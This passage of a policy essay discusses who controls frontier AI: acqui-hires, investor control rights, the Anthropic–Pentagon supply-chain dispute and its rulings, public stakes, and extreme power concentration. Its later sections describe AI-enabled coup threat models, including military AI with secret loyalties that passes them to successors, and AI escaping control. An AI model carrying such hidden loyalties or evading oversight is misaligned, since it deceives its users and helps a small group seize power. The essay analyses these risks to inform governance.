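Such deals are faster than a merger and let the buyer leave behind the parts it does not want. They may also avoid a merger review, though not always. Britain's competition authority decided in September 2024 that Microsoft's hiring of the Inflection team counted as a merger, and then cleared it.

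In July 2025 Google made a similar deal with Windsurf, which made an AI tool for programmers. OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion, but the sale collapsed, reportedly in part because Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI would have given Microsoft access to Windsurf's technology. Google then paid about $2.4 billion to hire Windsurf's chief executive and some of its researchers and to take a non-exclusive licence to its technology, without buying any shares. Three days later another start-up, Cognition, bought the rest of Windsurf, including its product and most of its employees.

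These deals are a serious problem for any control right that belongs to a company. Suppose the 40-person team has a trust with a veto over military uses, and a large company hires 35 of them and offers to license the method. The trust could refuse the licence or insist that it include the veto. But it usually can't stop people from leaving, and with their help the buyer can rebuild much of the method, provided they don't copy trade secrets. The trust's veto would then apply only to the original company and its five remaining employees.

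### What would test each device

| Device | Event that would test it | Has it happened? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's ethics board | Google wants a use that the founders had ruled out | Yes, by the account of staff who objected to military contracts in 2024 | Google kept the decision and later dropped its public pledge |
| OpenAI's nonprofit board | The directors dismiss a chief executive whom the backer supports | Yes, in November 2023 | They reinstated him, and three of the four left the board |
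| OpenAI's AGI clause | OpenAI declares AGI and Microsoft stands to lose access | No | The companies weakened the clause in 2025 and dropped it from their published terms in 2026 |
| Anthropic's trust | Its directors block something that the founders and shareholders badly want | No public case | The failsafe majority remains untried |
| Anthropic's split investors | A large backer threatens to cut off money or computing to get its way | No public case | Anthropic has kept adding suppliers |

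Unlike the others, the AGI clause would have taken effect on a single future date. This was a weakness because Microsoft had years to bargain it away, and each new investment was a chance to do so. A right that the first mover uses every month, such as appointing directors, is harder to trade away unnoticed. OpenAI's directors used their authority and still failed, but the episode was public, and two years later regulators insisted that the nonprofit keep its powers.

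### The backers' case

Microsoft's executives see the partnership very differently than Musk does. Nadella testified that nobody else was willing to fund OpenAI and that Microsoft could have lost all $13 billion. He called the decision a "one-way door". Microsoft could not afford one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for itself, so its own AI teams went without. In April 2022 he wrote to colleagues that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. Microsoft had supplied the software for IBM's personal computers and then outgrown IBM.

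The possible reward was also large. A memo to Microsoft's board in January 2023 projected a return of $92 billion on the $13 billion. If the only other outcome had been losing the whole investment, Microsoft would have needed about a one-in-seven chance of success to break even, before counting its cloud sales to OpenAI. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue in the quarter to September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's total.

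Donors had years to fund OpenAI without asking for anything back, and Musk himself gave about $40 million. A nonprofit with strict principles and no computers would have had little influence over AI. Microsoft also needed some protection, because without its veto OpenAI could have taken the money and then merged with a competitor or dissolved the company. A backer can reasonably ask for such a veto, a high return, and a licence that survives if its partner collapses.

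The argument is weaker for rights that have little to do with protecting the investment. Microsoft could have earned its $92 billion under the original clause, which gave it rights to everything OpenAI built before AGI but nothing after. It accepted that limit in 2019, when the risk was greatest. It gained access to post-AGI models in 2025, when its stake was already worth about ten times what it had paid.

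## AI companies and the state

Microsoft could put pressure on OpenAI as an investor, a supplier and a possible employer of its staff. A government can be a customer and an investor too, but it also makes the rules. A defence ministry that dislikes a supplier's terms can refuse to sign, as a company can, but it can also use the law to penalise the supplier for those terms.

A state may be able to get better terms by threatening to make the other side's alternatives worse. In the earlier example, a deal was worth $100 million, the 40-person team could earn $20 million without it, and an equal split of the $80 million surplus gave the team $60 million in total. Suppose a state can credibly threaten to scare away the team's other customers, so that the team would lose $40 million if talks failed. The surplus rises to $140 million, and the team gets −$40 million + $70 million = $30 million. The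 threat halves the team's share even though the state's own alternative to a deal hasn't improved. How credible such a threat is depends on the law.

### What American law allows

| Legal tool | What triggers it | What the government can do | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy order (Invention Secrecy Act of 1951) | Somebody applies for a patent, and a defence agency thinks publication might harm national security | Withhold the patent and make disclosure a crime | Outside war or a national emergency, each order lasts a year unless renewed; the inventor can claim compensation |
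| Government use of patents (28 U.S.C. § 1498) | The government, or a contractor working for it, uses a patented invention | Carry on without a licence, because the owner cannot get an injunction | The owner can sue for reasonable compensation; the law does not cover unpatented know-how |
| Defense Production Act of 1950 | The president considers an order necessary or appropriate for national defence | Make a company accept the order and fill it before others | It does not cover contracts of employment |
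| Export controls | A company sends controlled technology abroad, or shows it to a foreign national inside the United States | Require a licence and refuse to grant it | Published information is mostly exempt; the controls do not oblige anyone to supply the government |
| Supply-chain exclusion (10 U.S.C. § 3252 and a 2018 procurement law) | An agency head decides that a supplier's product is a security risk | Shut the supplier out of certain contracts, even as a subcontractor | The agency must find that milder measures are not reasonably available; courts can review the decision |

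Secrecy orders and government use both depend on patents, so neither law covers the 40-person team's method if the team never applies for one. The government also cannot normally classify information that it does not own or control. The main exception is nuclear weapons data, which the Atomic Energy Act makes secret no matter who produces it.

Under the Defense Production Act, the government could make the team do a weapons laboratory's jobs before anyone else's, but it could not stop the 40 employees from resigning. It is much less clear whether the government could order a product the team does not sell, such as a version of its product without the usual restrictions.

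Export controls can remove a rival bidder. A team that wants a Japanese company to compete with an American one may need a licence to explain the method in Tokyo, or even to a foreign engineer on its own staff. The US government can also cut off access suddenly. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* that the government ordered Anthropic to suspend two models in June 2026, and developers in India lost them overnight.

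The British government has similar powers. Its departments can use patented inventions without the owner's permission, though they generally have to pay. It also has broad power over whom a company can make deals with. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, anyone buying more than 25% of a company in a sensitive field such as AI must get approval first, and ministers can examine deals for technology as well as for shares. In 2022 they stopped the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company. The government could therefore block a British first mover's deal even after both sides had agreed on good terms.

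### From a $200 million contract to a blacklist

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon began over one clause in a contract. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes the dispute in detail.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. Anthropic received a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms for military users were looser than those for the public, allowing uses such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. But they had always prohibited two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare".

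That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract.

Anthropic had a different reason for each ban. Dario Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given the possible consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, a promise to obey the law did not satisfy Anthropic, which argued that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI could do. An agency may be allowed to buy phone location records, for example, but until recently it would have needed too many analysts to track millions of people with them.

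Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If so, the two sides agreed on most uses and disagreed mainly about who should decide.

In January, after American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's part in a military operation. Press reports said Anthropic had raised concerns about the Maduro raid with the software company Palantir. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the operation. Emil Michael, the under secretary handling the negotiations, still later cited the executive's question as a reason to doubt the company.

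Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to serve without restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He had also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

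At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving some up to six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic, including work unrelated to defence.

The formal paperwork followed on 3 March. It was based on a four-page memo that Michael had written, although the Pentagon's rules required a risk assessment from its intelligence under secretary. Anthropic received its notice on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

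More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about the designation. The company estimated that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, at least ten times the maximum value of the contract. It sued on 9 March.

### The California ruling

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic had to go to two courts. The older law, Section 3252, lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier because of the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled against them on 27 August.

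Lin held that Section 3252 concerns covert acts, such as hiding malicious code, and that openly insisting on a contract term is not a covert act. The government no longer argued that Anthropic had a back door into its models. Anthropic could not reach, change or switch off a model once it was running on military systems, and could not see what the military asked the model. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also tested each new model before using it. In Lin's view, Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other company's.

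She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for speaking publicly. The restrictions had been in place for two years without anyone calling them a security risk. Officials first suggested this after newspapers reported the dispute, and they acted the day after Amodei's public refusal. Michael's memo complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government had also threatened to declare the company essential under the Defense Production Act, which was hard to reconcile with believing it was a saboteur.

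Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she noted that nobody disputed the Pentagon's freedom to choose another vendor. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that her ruling also blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. The government had conceded that no statute authorised the order to contractors.

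### The appeals court divides

Challenges under the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In April that court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It compared a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company with the danger of judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September the court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon.

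The D.C. Circuit's decision in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) depends largely on the meaning of "manipulate". The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its use. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, took "manipulate" to mean skilfully controlling something, whatever the motive. The test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to the opinion as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

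The majority gave these further reasons:

- Anthropic might have no way to switch off a model already in use, but it shapes the behaviour of each new version through training. The Pentagon could not rely for ever on models "trapped in amber".
- A restricted model might stop working during an operation and cause it to fail.
- Checking every use by every contractor would be slow and uncertain, so Hegseth could reasonably prefer a clean break.
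- Anthropic had a chance to respond after the designation, and Hegseth rejected its arguments in June, so the lack of earlier notice did it no harm.
- Anthropic's views on AI safety were protected speech, but the Pentagon had excluded it for refusing a contract term and not for those views.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" should take its meaning from neighbouring words such as "sabotage", so that the law covers deliberate subversion by deception but not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions that the government dislikes. She also warned that the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

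Suppose the 40-person team's contract bans one military use, and the team openly trains its next version to refuse it. The majority would say this shows that the team can manipulate the product to deny a function. Henderson would call it an ordinary restriction that the buyer can accept or reject. The majority's reading is helped by the fact that "maliciously" is attached to only one verb in the list. But the list opens with sabotage, which supports Henderson, because that would be odd if the list were meant to cover disagreements over licence terms.

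CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) argues that the court's majority turned a defence against foreign spying into a way to coerce suppliers. CCIA, a technology trade association, backed Anthropic in court and so has an interest in the outcome. Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) also faults the court, for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

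The two courts do not directly contradict each other on the statutes, and the D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. But they disagree about motive, since Lin found retaliation where the majority saw only a failed negotiation. Lin's evidence on timing is strong, but the majority's view also has support, because Anthropic had advocated AI safety for years and lost its place only after it refused the clause.

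On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to it. Morse cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. The designation under the 2018 law remains in force in the meantime.

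### A supplier's refusal and an elected government's objection

Anthropic has an obvious case. Companies routinely choose their customers and products, and a developer often knows better than a buyer where its product fails. If a manufacturer says its helicopter is unsafe above a certain altitude, an army may ignore the advice or buy another helicopter, but it does not usually accuse the manufacturer of sabotage. If a government punishes such warnings, companies will give fewer of them. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, even though their companies stood to gain from its exclusion. A group of former service secretaries and retired senior officers also filed a brief in its support.

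The government's objection is also serious. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can pass laws about surveillance and weapons, but neither can remove Anthropic's chief executive. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a vital supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses". According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders had said in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the bans. They may have meant this as a concession, but an officer planning for a missile attack would worry about having to wait for the company to answer.

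These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because a supplier can have the right to refuse a use while the government keeps the right to buy elsewhere. Anthropic had offered an orderly exit, which would have freed the Pentagon from the veto without any designation. The government says that ordinary procurement would not have been enough, because Claude could return through a subcontractor. That concern is real, but Lin pointed out that it did not appear in Michael's memo and that normal rules already allow some control over subcontractors. The concern also cannot explain the attempt to stop contractors from buying Claude for purely civilian work.

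### How much a usage limit can control

Anthropic's bans were contractual promises that it had no technical means of enforcing. It could not see the military's requests to Claude, so it might never have learned of a breach. When an executive asked about one operation, the question was used as evidence against the company. A first mover that wants a veto therefore also needs a right to information, and ideally someone other than its own executives to ask sensitive questions.

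A limit built into the model is harder to ignore than one in a contract, but the D.C. Circuit's majority treated the supplier's ability to impose such a limit as the risk. The executive branch had already gone further in June, when, Constantin reports, a presidential memo barred suppliers from disabling, degrading or modifying a model that troops depend on unless the government approved. If the courts let both the ruling and the memo stand, an American supplier may have to secure any limit it wants before the military starts relying on its product.

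Anthropic was also replaceable. By September the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work to other suppliers and expected to finish that month. It could get nearly as much from AI without Anthropic, so in terms of the compliance condition, it gained little by honouring the bans. A supplier that nobody can replace faces the opposite danger, because the government is more likely to call it essential and use the Defense Production Act. Hegseth made both threats in the same meeting.

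Rivals accepted weaker limits. Elon Musk's xAI had reportedly agreed to all lawful uses in classified systems a few days before Anthropic's deadline. OpenAI's deal also made lawful use the general rule. Its published terms barred the military from using its models to independently direct autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control. This sounds close to Anthropic's ban but gives OpenAI much less control, because the Pentagon can change its own policy. OpenAI added surveillance terms a few days later that go further, since they mention commercially purchased data, which the government can often buy legally.

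Anthropic kept its right to refuse, but refusing hurt the company badly and ended its influence over what the Pentagon does with AI. Whether the refusal prevented any harm depends on what the Pentagon's other suppliers allow. It also made the disagreement public, and Congress could still write similar limits into law. Those limits would bind every supplier and have the democratic authority that a company's terms lack.

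The damage to Anthropic has been smaller than it might have been, partly because the government still wanted its products. In April, officials were discussing Anthropic's new model, Mythos, with Amodei while fighting the company in court, and the National Security Agency had reportedly started using the model. But a designation can also affect customers whom the law does not cover. Contractors remain nervous, and in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome suggest that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products altogether.

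### Government shareholdings

In the summer of 2026, American politicians and executives began discussing public ownership of part of the AI industry. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a 50% public stake in the large AI companies. President Trump spoke favourably of a public stake in June but did not commit to that figure, and Sam Altman reportedly suggested 5%.

These remain proposals. Compulsory stakes on Sanders's scale would almost certainly need an act of Congress, and Altman's reported idea would need the agreement of other companies and their shareholders.

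A government's control over a company depends more on the rights attached to its stake than on the size of the stake, as two deals that the Trump administration made in 2025 show. The administration bought about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, but took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the board on most questions. When the Japanese company Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel, the government took a single "golden share" that pays it essentially nothing but lets the president block certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters or sending production abroad.

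Suppose an AI company makes an annual profit of $20 billion and pays all of it to shareholders. A 5% stake earns the public $1 billion a year, but the other shareholders can outvote it. A non-voting 50% stake earns $10 billion but gives the public no say in decisions. A golden share might earn nothing but let the state block the company from selling its most capable model to a foreign army. The first two stakes are ways to share the profits from AI with the public, while the golden share is a way to control how AI is used.

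A government's large claim on profits can also weaken its control. A government that expects $10 billion a year from AI companies has a reason to approve a risky product or be lenient with a monopoly. Giving a state 5% may earn the first mover some goodwill, but Altman's idea would not by itself oblige the government to respect any company's limits on military use.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, four days after the D.C. Circuit's ruling, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in November. The accord consists of voluntary commitments, and it shows how quickly companies and a government can reach an agreement when they don't have to wait for Congress.

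*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story of 3 December 2026, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

Achieving as much by statute might have taken years, and a company can learn useful things from an auditor even if it isn't required to hire one. But the auditors are due a month before the standards. Each company also hires its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. Because the commitments are voluntary, a company could drop them when they became expensive, or a later president could lose interest.

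The accord may be less voluntary in practice than it appears. All six companies sell to the government, need its permission for some exports, or hope for favourable rules, and all of them have seen what happened to Anthropic. This pressure could make the accord more effective than its wording suggests, but it depends on what one administration wants, and the next may want something else. An accord like this is a reasonable way for a first mover to reach a quick understanding with a state, as long as the first mover does not assume the understanding gives it any rights.

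### Whether the state should own the developer

Nationalisation would settle the argument about private vetoes by removing the private company. Supporters can point out that a government is already responsible for defence and public safety, and can protect secrets from foreign spies far better than a company can. A single public project could also slow down if its tests went badly, without the risk of a domestic competitor overtaking it. Few people think a private company should own nuclear weapons, and if AI becomes as decisive in war as many people in the industry predict, it would be strange to leave it under the control of whichever founders developed it first.

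Taking over an AI company would be difficult, however. During the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and in 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so without Congress. The Constitution also requires the government to pay just compensation for property it takes. Microsoft's 27% stake in OpenAI was worth $135 billion in October 2025, so the whole company was worth about $500 billion, roughly half the annual US defence budget at the time.

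If a government nationalised an AI laboratory, it would own the computers and the models, but the researchers could leave. Sixteen of Whittle's engineers followed him out of Power Jets after the British state took it over. An AI laboratory's staff would have better-paid jobs to go to, unless the government nationalised those employers too.

The loss of competition is another reason for caution. The Pentagon could replace most uses of Claude within about seven months because several companies made similar models. With a single national developer, the military would have no other supplier if the models proved unreliable, and nobody outside the government could refuse its demands. Had the state owned Anthropic in February 2026, Amodei could have objected only internally, and Hegseth could have replaced him immediately.

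A government can own an AI developer without ministers running everything. The University of California ran the Los Alamos laboratory under government contract for decades, and Congress could give a public AI developer an independent board or forbid certain uses by law. But a government that takes over a laboratory in a crisis will probably write those rules afterwards, when the people they are meant to restrain already control the technology.

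## Why concentrated control is a recognised risk

Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about which of them should decide how the military uses AI. If AI becomes far more capable, it could be dangerous for either to decide alone, and even more dangerous if they agreed and nobody else could object. The danger comes from how few people are in control, so it exists even when the first mover means well.

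### Market power and extreme power concentration

Power concentration can mean anything from a monopoly to a dictatorship. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, call it extreme only if AI helps one actor or a small group gain power, they use that power to severely disempower most people, and the result becomes so entrenched that nobody can contest or reverse it.

Some companies in the AI industry already have considerable market power. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in early 2026, and that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supplied 88% of the language-model services that businesses build into their own software.

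A dominant company can overcharge its customers, but it still needs workers, buyers and courts to enforce its contracts, and a government can tax it or break it up. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that no company today earns even 1% of the world's income.

Market power could still grow into power over the government. If the tax office, the banks and the army all depended on one company's AI, that company could dictate terms to the government that was supposed to regulate it. However, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentration alone doesn't establish a catastrophe. Anyone predicting one must also explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the usual ways of correcting it fail.

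### What a decisive strategic advantage requires

The most dramatic route to extreme concentration of control is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough to dominate every rival. Forethought imagines a project that could disarm other armies without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building superintelligence. At least four things would have to happen for a leader in AI to gain such an advantage.

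The lead would have to grow, as it might in an intelligence explosion, where AI does the research that produces its successors. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) presents preliminary evidence that better software alone could cause one. The paper's contributors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Anthropic reported that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

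Once AI does all the research, the pace of progress depends largely on r, a quantity that compares the growth of the AI workforce with the increasing difficulty of new discoveries. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range and no other obstacle slowed research, progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half.

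Suppose a leader follows that kind of curve, and a rival follows the same curve four months behind. After 18 months, the leader is progressing at ten times today's pace and the rival at only about three times. The gap between them has grown from four months of progress at today's pace to about 22 months. But the rival will reach the leader's current level four months later, so the leader has only four months to use its advantage. The acceleration may never happen. If research experiments need proportionally more computing power as models get larger, the limited data suggest that software alone cannot produce it.

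The leader would also have to keep its lead. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that AI companies cannot currently prevent a well-resourced state from stealing their models. Most observers put the companies' security at level 2 or 3, on a scale where level 5 means security against such a state's most determined attacks. A rival could also train its own model on the answers of the leader's model, or sabotage a data centre.

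Next, the leader would have to turn better AI into military power. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* lists the capabilities that believers in this scenario expect, including huge drone swarms, missile defences that stop a nuclear attack, and cyberattacks that prevent an enemy from retaliating. However, the drones would have to be built, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that robotics has progressed comparatively slowly. The leader would also have to overcome its rivals' nuclear deterrents, because it could not dominate a country that could still destroy its cities. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that the political scientist James Fearon doubts that even superintelligence could defeat the countermeasures that protect such a deterrent.

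Finally, the leader would have to stay in control of its own AI. A very fast acceleration makes that harder, and if the AI escapes control, no human group has the advantage.

If each of these four steps has a 60% chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the chance of all four is about 13%. These numbers are only an illustration, but they show why a confident prediction of world domination needs strong evidence at every step. Fear of a decisive advantage can do harm even if nobody can achieve one. Rendall and colleagues warn that states worried about a first strike might be quick to attack in a crisis.

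### Why rulers have needed other people

Power could also become dangerously concentrated without any project getting far ahead. A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, also called *Extreme power concentration*, treats the automation of labour as the main cause and a decisive lead as something that would make it worse. The argument goes like this:

- Rulers have always needed the cooperation of many soldiers, officials and workers.
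- AI could do much of the work that these people do.
- A few people may direct the AI.
- Those few could therefore take or keep power with much less cooperation from everyone else.

People in power have depended on the cooperation of many others, who can withhold it. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can delay an order, and workers can strike. Even the Manhattan Project, which was secret, employed 130,000 people at its peak. The same check operates inside companies. OpenAI's employees were able to force Sam Altman's return in 2023 because they were hard to replace. If AI had been doing most of their research, the directors could have let them leave. Some people would have preferred that outcome, but the employees would have lost their influence over the decision.

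The second premise is partly a forecast. 80,000 Hours cites a survey in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could do all human tasks by 2047. The same survey gave a 50% chance of automating all human occupations only by 2116, so the answer depends heavily on the wording. Replacing soldiers and police would also require reliable robots. But a group doesn't have to replace everyone to seize power. A few battalions have sometimes done so by persuading the rest of the army to stay in barracks.

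The third premise depends on decisions that people have yet to make. An army could train its AI systems to obey the law and refuse illegal orders, or to obey the president in all circumstances. It could require several officials to approve a major operation, or only one. The third premise is the easiest to make false, so it is probably the most useful to work on.

Automation could also weaken people's influence more slowly, by changing where tax revenue comes from. Workers now receive about 55% of national income, according to the LessWrong post. If that share falls, governments will collect less from wages and more from the owners of AI and other capital. The post compares such governments to oil states, which can fund themselves without a productive population and often govern badly. A democratic government would still face elections, but would have less financial reason to keep its citizens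 healthy, educated and content.

Rose Hadshar, a Forethought researcher, thinks power could become extremely concentrated without a coup. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, she said that today's checks and balances evolved over centuries to work at human speed. A group with a vast and very fast AI workforce might get around them.

### AI-enabled coups

An AI-enabled coup is an illegal seizure of power in which AI systems do work that once required human supporters. 80,000 Hours describes three ways that somebody might gain control of enough military AI:

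- A flawed chain of command: the army trains its systems to obey one leader above the law, and that leader misuses them.
- Secret loyalties: the systems appear to serve their official users but actually serve somebody else, as a spy does.
- Hacking: an attacker with much better AI takes over or disables many military systems at once.

Secret loyalties are especially worrying because a disloyal AI system that helped build its successors might pass its loyalty on to them. The army could then end up using AI that secretly served a company executive or a foreign government. Outsiders would find this hard to detect if only one developer had AI that advanced.

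Forethought's Tom Davidson, quoted in the LessWrong post, compares a coup of this kind with the better-known fear that AI itself will take over. In both cases, superhuman AI seizes power, either for itself or for the small group that controls it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) suggests that the human version could come earlier, because ambitious people may already have money and high office. Later, more powerful AI could not easily undo the result, because the people who had seized power would control that AI too.

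Coups almost never happen in mature democracies, which gives some reason to doubt the risk. The LessWrong post attributes this record to the legitimacy of elected governments, the number of people who can block an order, and professional norms among soldiers and officials. All of these depend on a coup leader needing many people to cooperate. The record therefore deserves considerable weight while armies are human, but it will be a weaker guide if they automate.

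A regime that took power this way might also last much longer than earlier ones. The Khmer Rouge killed about a quarter of Cambodia's population between 1975 and 1979, and their rule ended when Vietnam invaded. A regime with no foreign rivals would not have to fear an invasion. It also would not have to end when its leader died, because AI systems could keep carrying out the leader's wishes.

### What an early deal joins together

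Before a deal, the 40-person team has the method, a large company has the money and machines, and the state has the courts and the army. Each can refuse to help the others. A deal combines the method with the company's money or the state's army, and may also remove a rival. A team that licenses its method exclusively can no longer help a competitor or an opposition party's investigators work out what the company or state is doing.

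Both sides of a deal have a financial reason to prefer exclusivity. In the earlier bargaining example, the method earned 100 if one company held it but only 60 in total if two did, so an exclusive deal gives the two sides 40 more to divide. Everyone else might be safer if two companies held the method.

80,000 Hours tells an invented story about a company called Apex AI, which makes a deal of this kind with the American government. The government puts all the country's AI development under one secret council. Apex uses its early lead to get three of the nine seats, and it supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. By 2035 its executives can steer almost every decision, because the other members rely on Apex's software for their information. The story isn't evidence that this will happen, but in it the first mover steers the state, which is the reverse of the usual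 worry about capture. A team that keeps a lasting say over a government's technology should expect the public to ask who oversees the team.

Even if the team's founders want control only to prevent abuse, they will eventually retire or sell their shares, and the counterparty's leaders will change too. People can also change their minds. Demis Hassabis and DeepMind's other founders asked Google to rule out weapons, but Hassabis later helped to announce the end of Google's pledge against them. He may have had good reasons, but anyone who had relied on his earlier view would have been disappointed.

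80,000 Hours argues that leaders who cannot lose power have little reason to keep serving other people when it becomes inconvenient. It concedes that such leaders might be unusually capable, or might have taken control reluctantly to stop someone more reckless. But outsiders have no good way to tell these leaders from those who merely describe themselves that way.

An early deal doesn't always concentrate power. If the team can actually veto some of the counterparty's uses of the technology, two groups share control that one might otherwise have held alone. If a single rival is about to take a commanding lead, a deal that lets a second company keep up could also reduce concentration. A non-exclusive licence concentrates power much less than an exclusive one, even if the first mover's intentions are the same.

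### Kokotajlo's case against secrecy

Early deals usually begin in private. In his 2025 essay *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argued that secrecy would make AGI much more dangerous. He guessed that companies typically had a new capability for three to nine months before announcing it. He expected the leaders of an AGI project to wait longer, for fear of a public backlash, faster competition or a shutdown.

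During that time, a few dozen people would have to work out whether the AI was safe. An even smaller group of executives and officials would decide which warnings to take seriously and whom the AI should obey if the company and the government disagreed. Kokotajlo thinks such a small group would probably miss a serious fault. If the AI worked as intended, the same group could use it to take over the government, or to protect themselves from blame for earlier mistakes.

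Kokotajlo thinks even selfish project leaders would want to tell the White House their secret. If they didn't tell the president, a whistleblower could alert him and he might shut the project down. If he already knew and had agreed to help keep the secret, he would probably regard the whistleblower as a traitor. In such an early deal, the state's protection would also cover the first mover's mistakes.

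Kokotajlo once thought that openness would cause a reckless race and that good people should try to develop the technology first. He changed his mind because he came to think that the race was happening anyway and that "even good guys will be tempted to abuse their power". He also expects China's government to find out what is happening regardless of what the American public is told. The Soviet Union learned about the Manhattan Project even though the work was kept secret from Congress.

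He proposes that companies report what their best internal systems can do, publish their reasons for thinking those systems are safe, and give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access. He does not want them to publish the models themselves. This fits the distinction between showing results and revealing a method, which the 40-person team already needs for its demonstration.

The proposal would harm an unknown team more than it would a famous laboratory. Foreign spies already watch OpenAI, so they might learn little from an announcement. But if nobody has heard of the 40 people, every rival would learn from their announcement that the method exists. The team could reasonably delay the announcement briefly while improving its security, as long as a few independent people knew about the result and were free to object.

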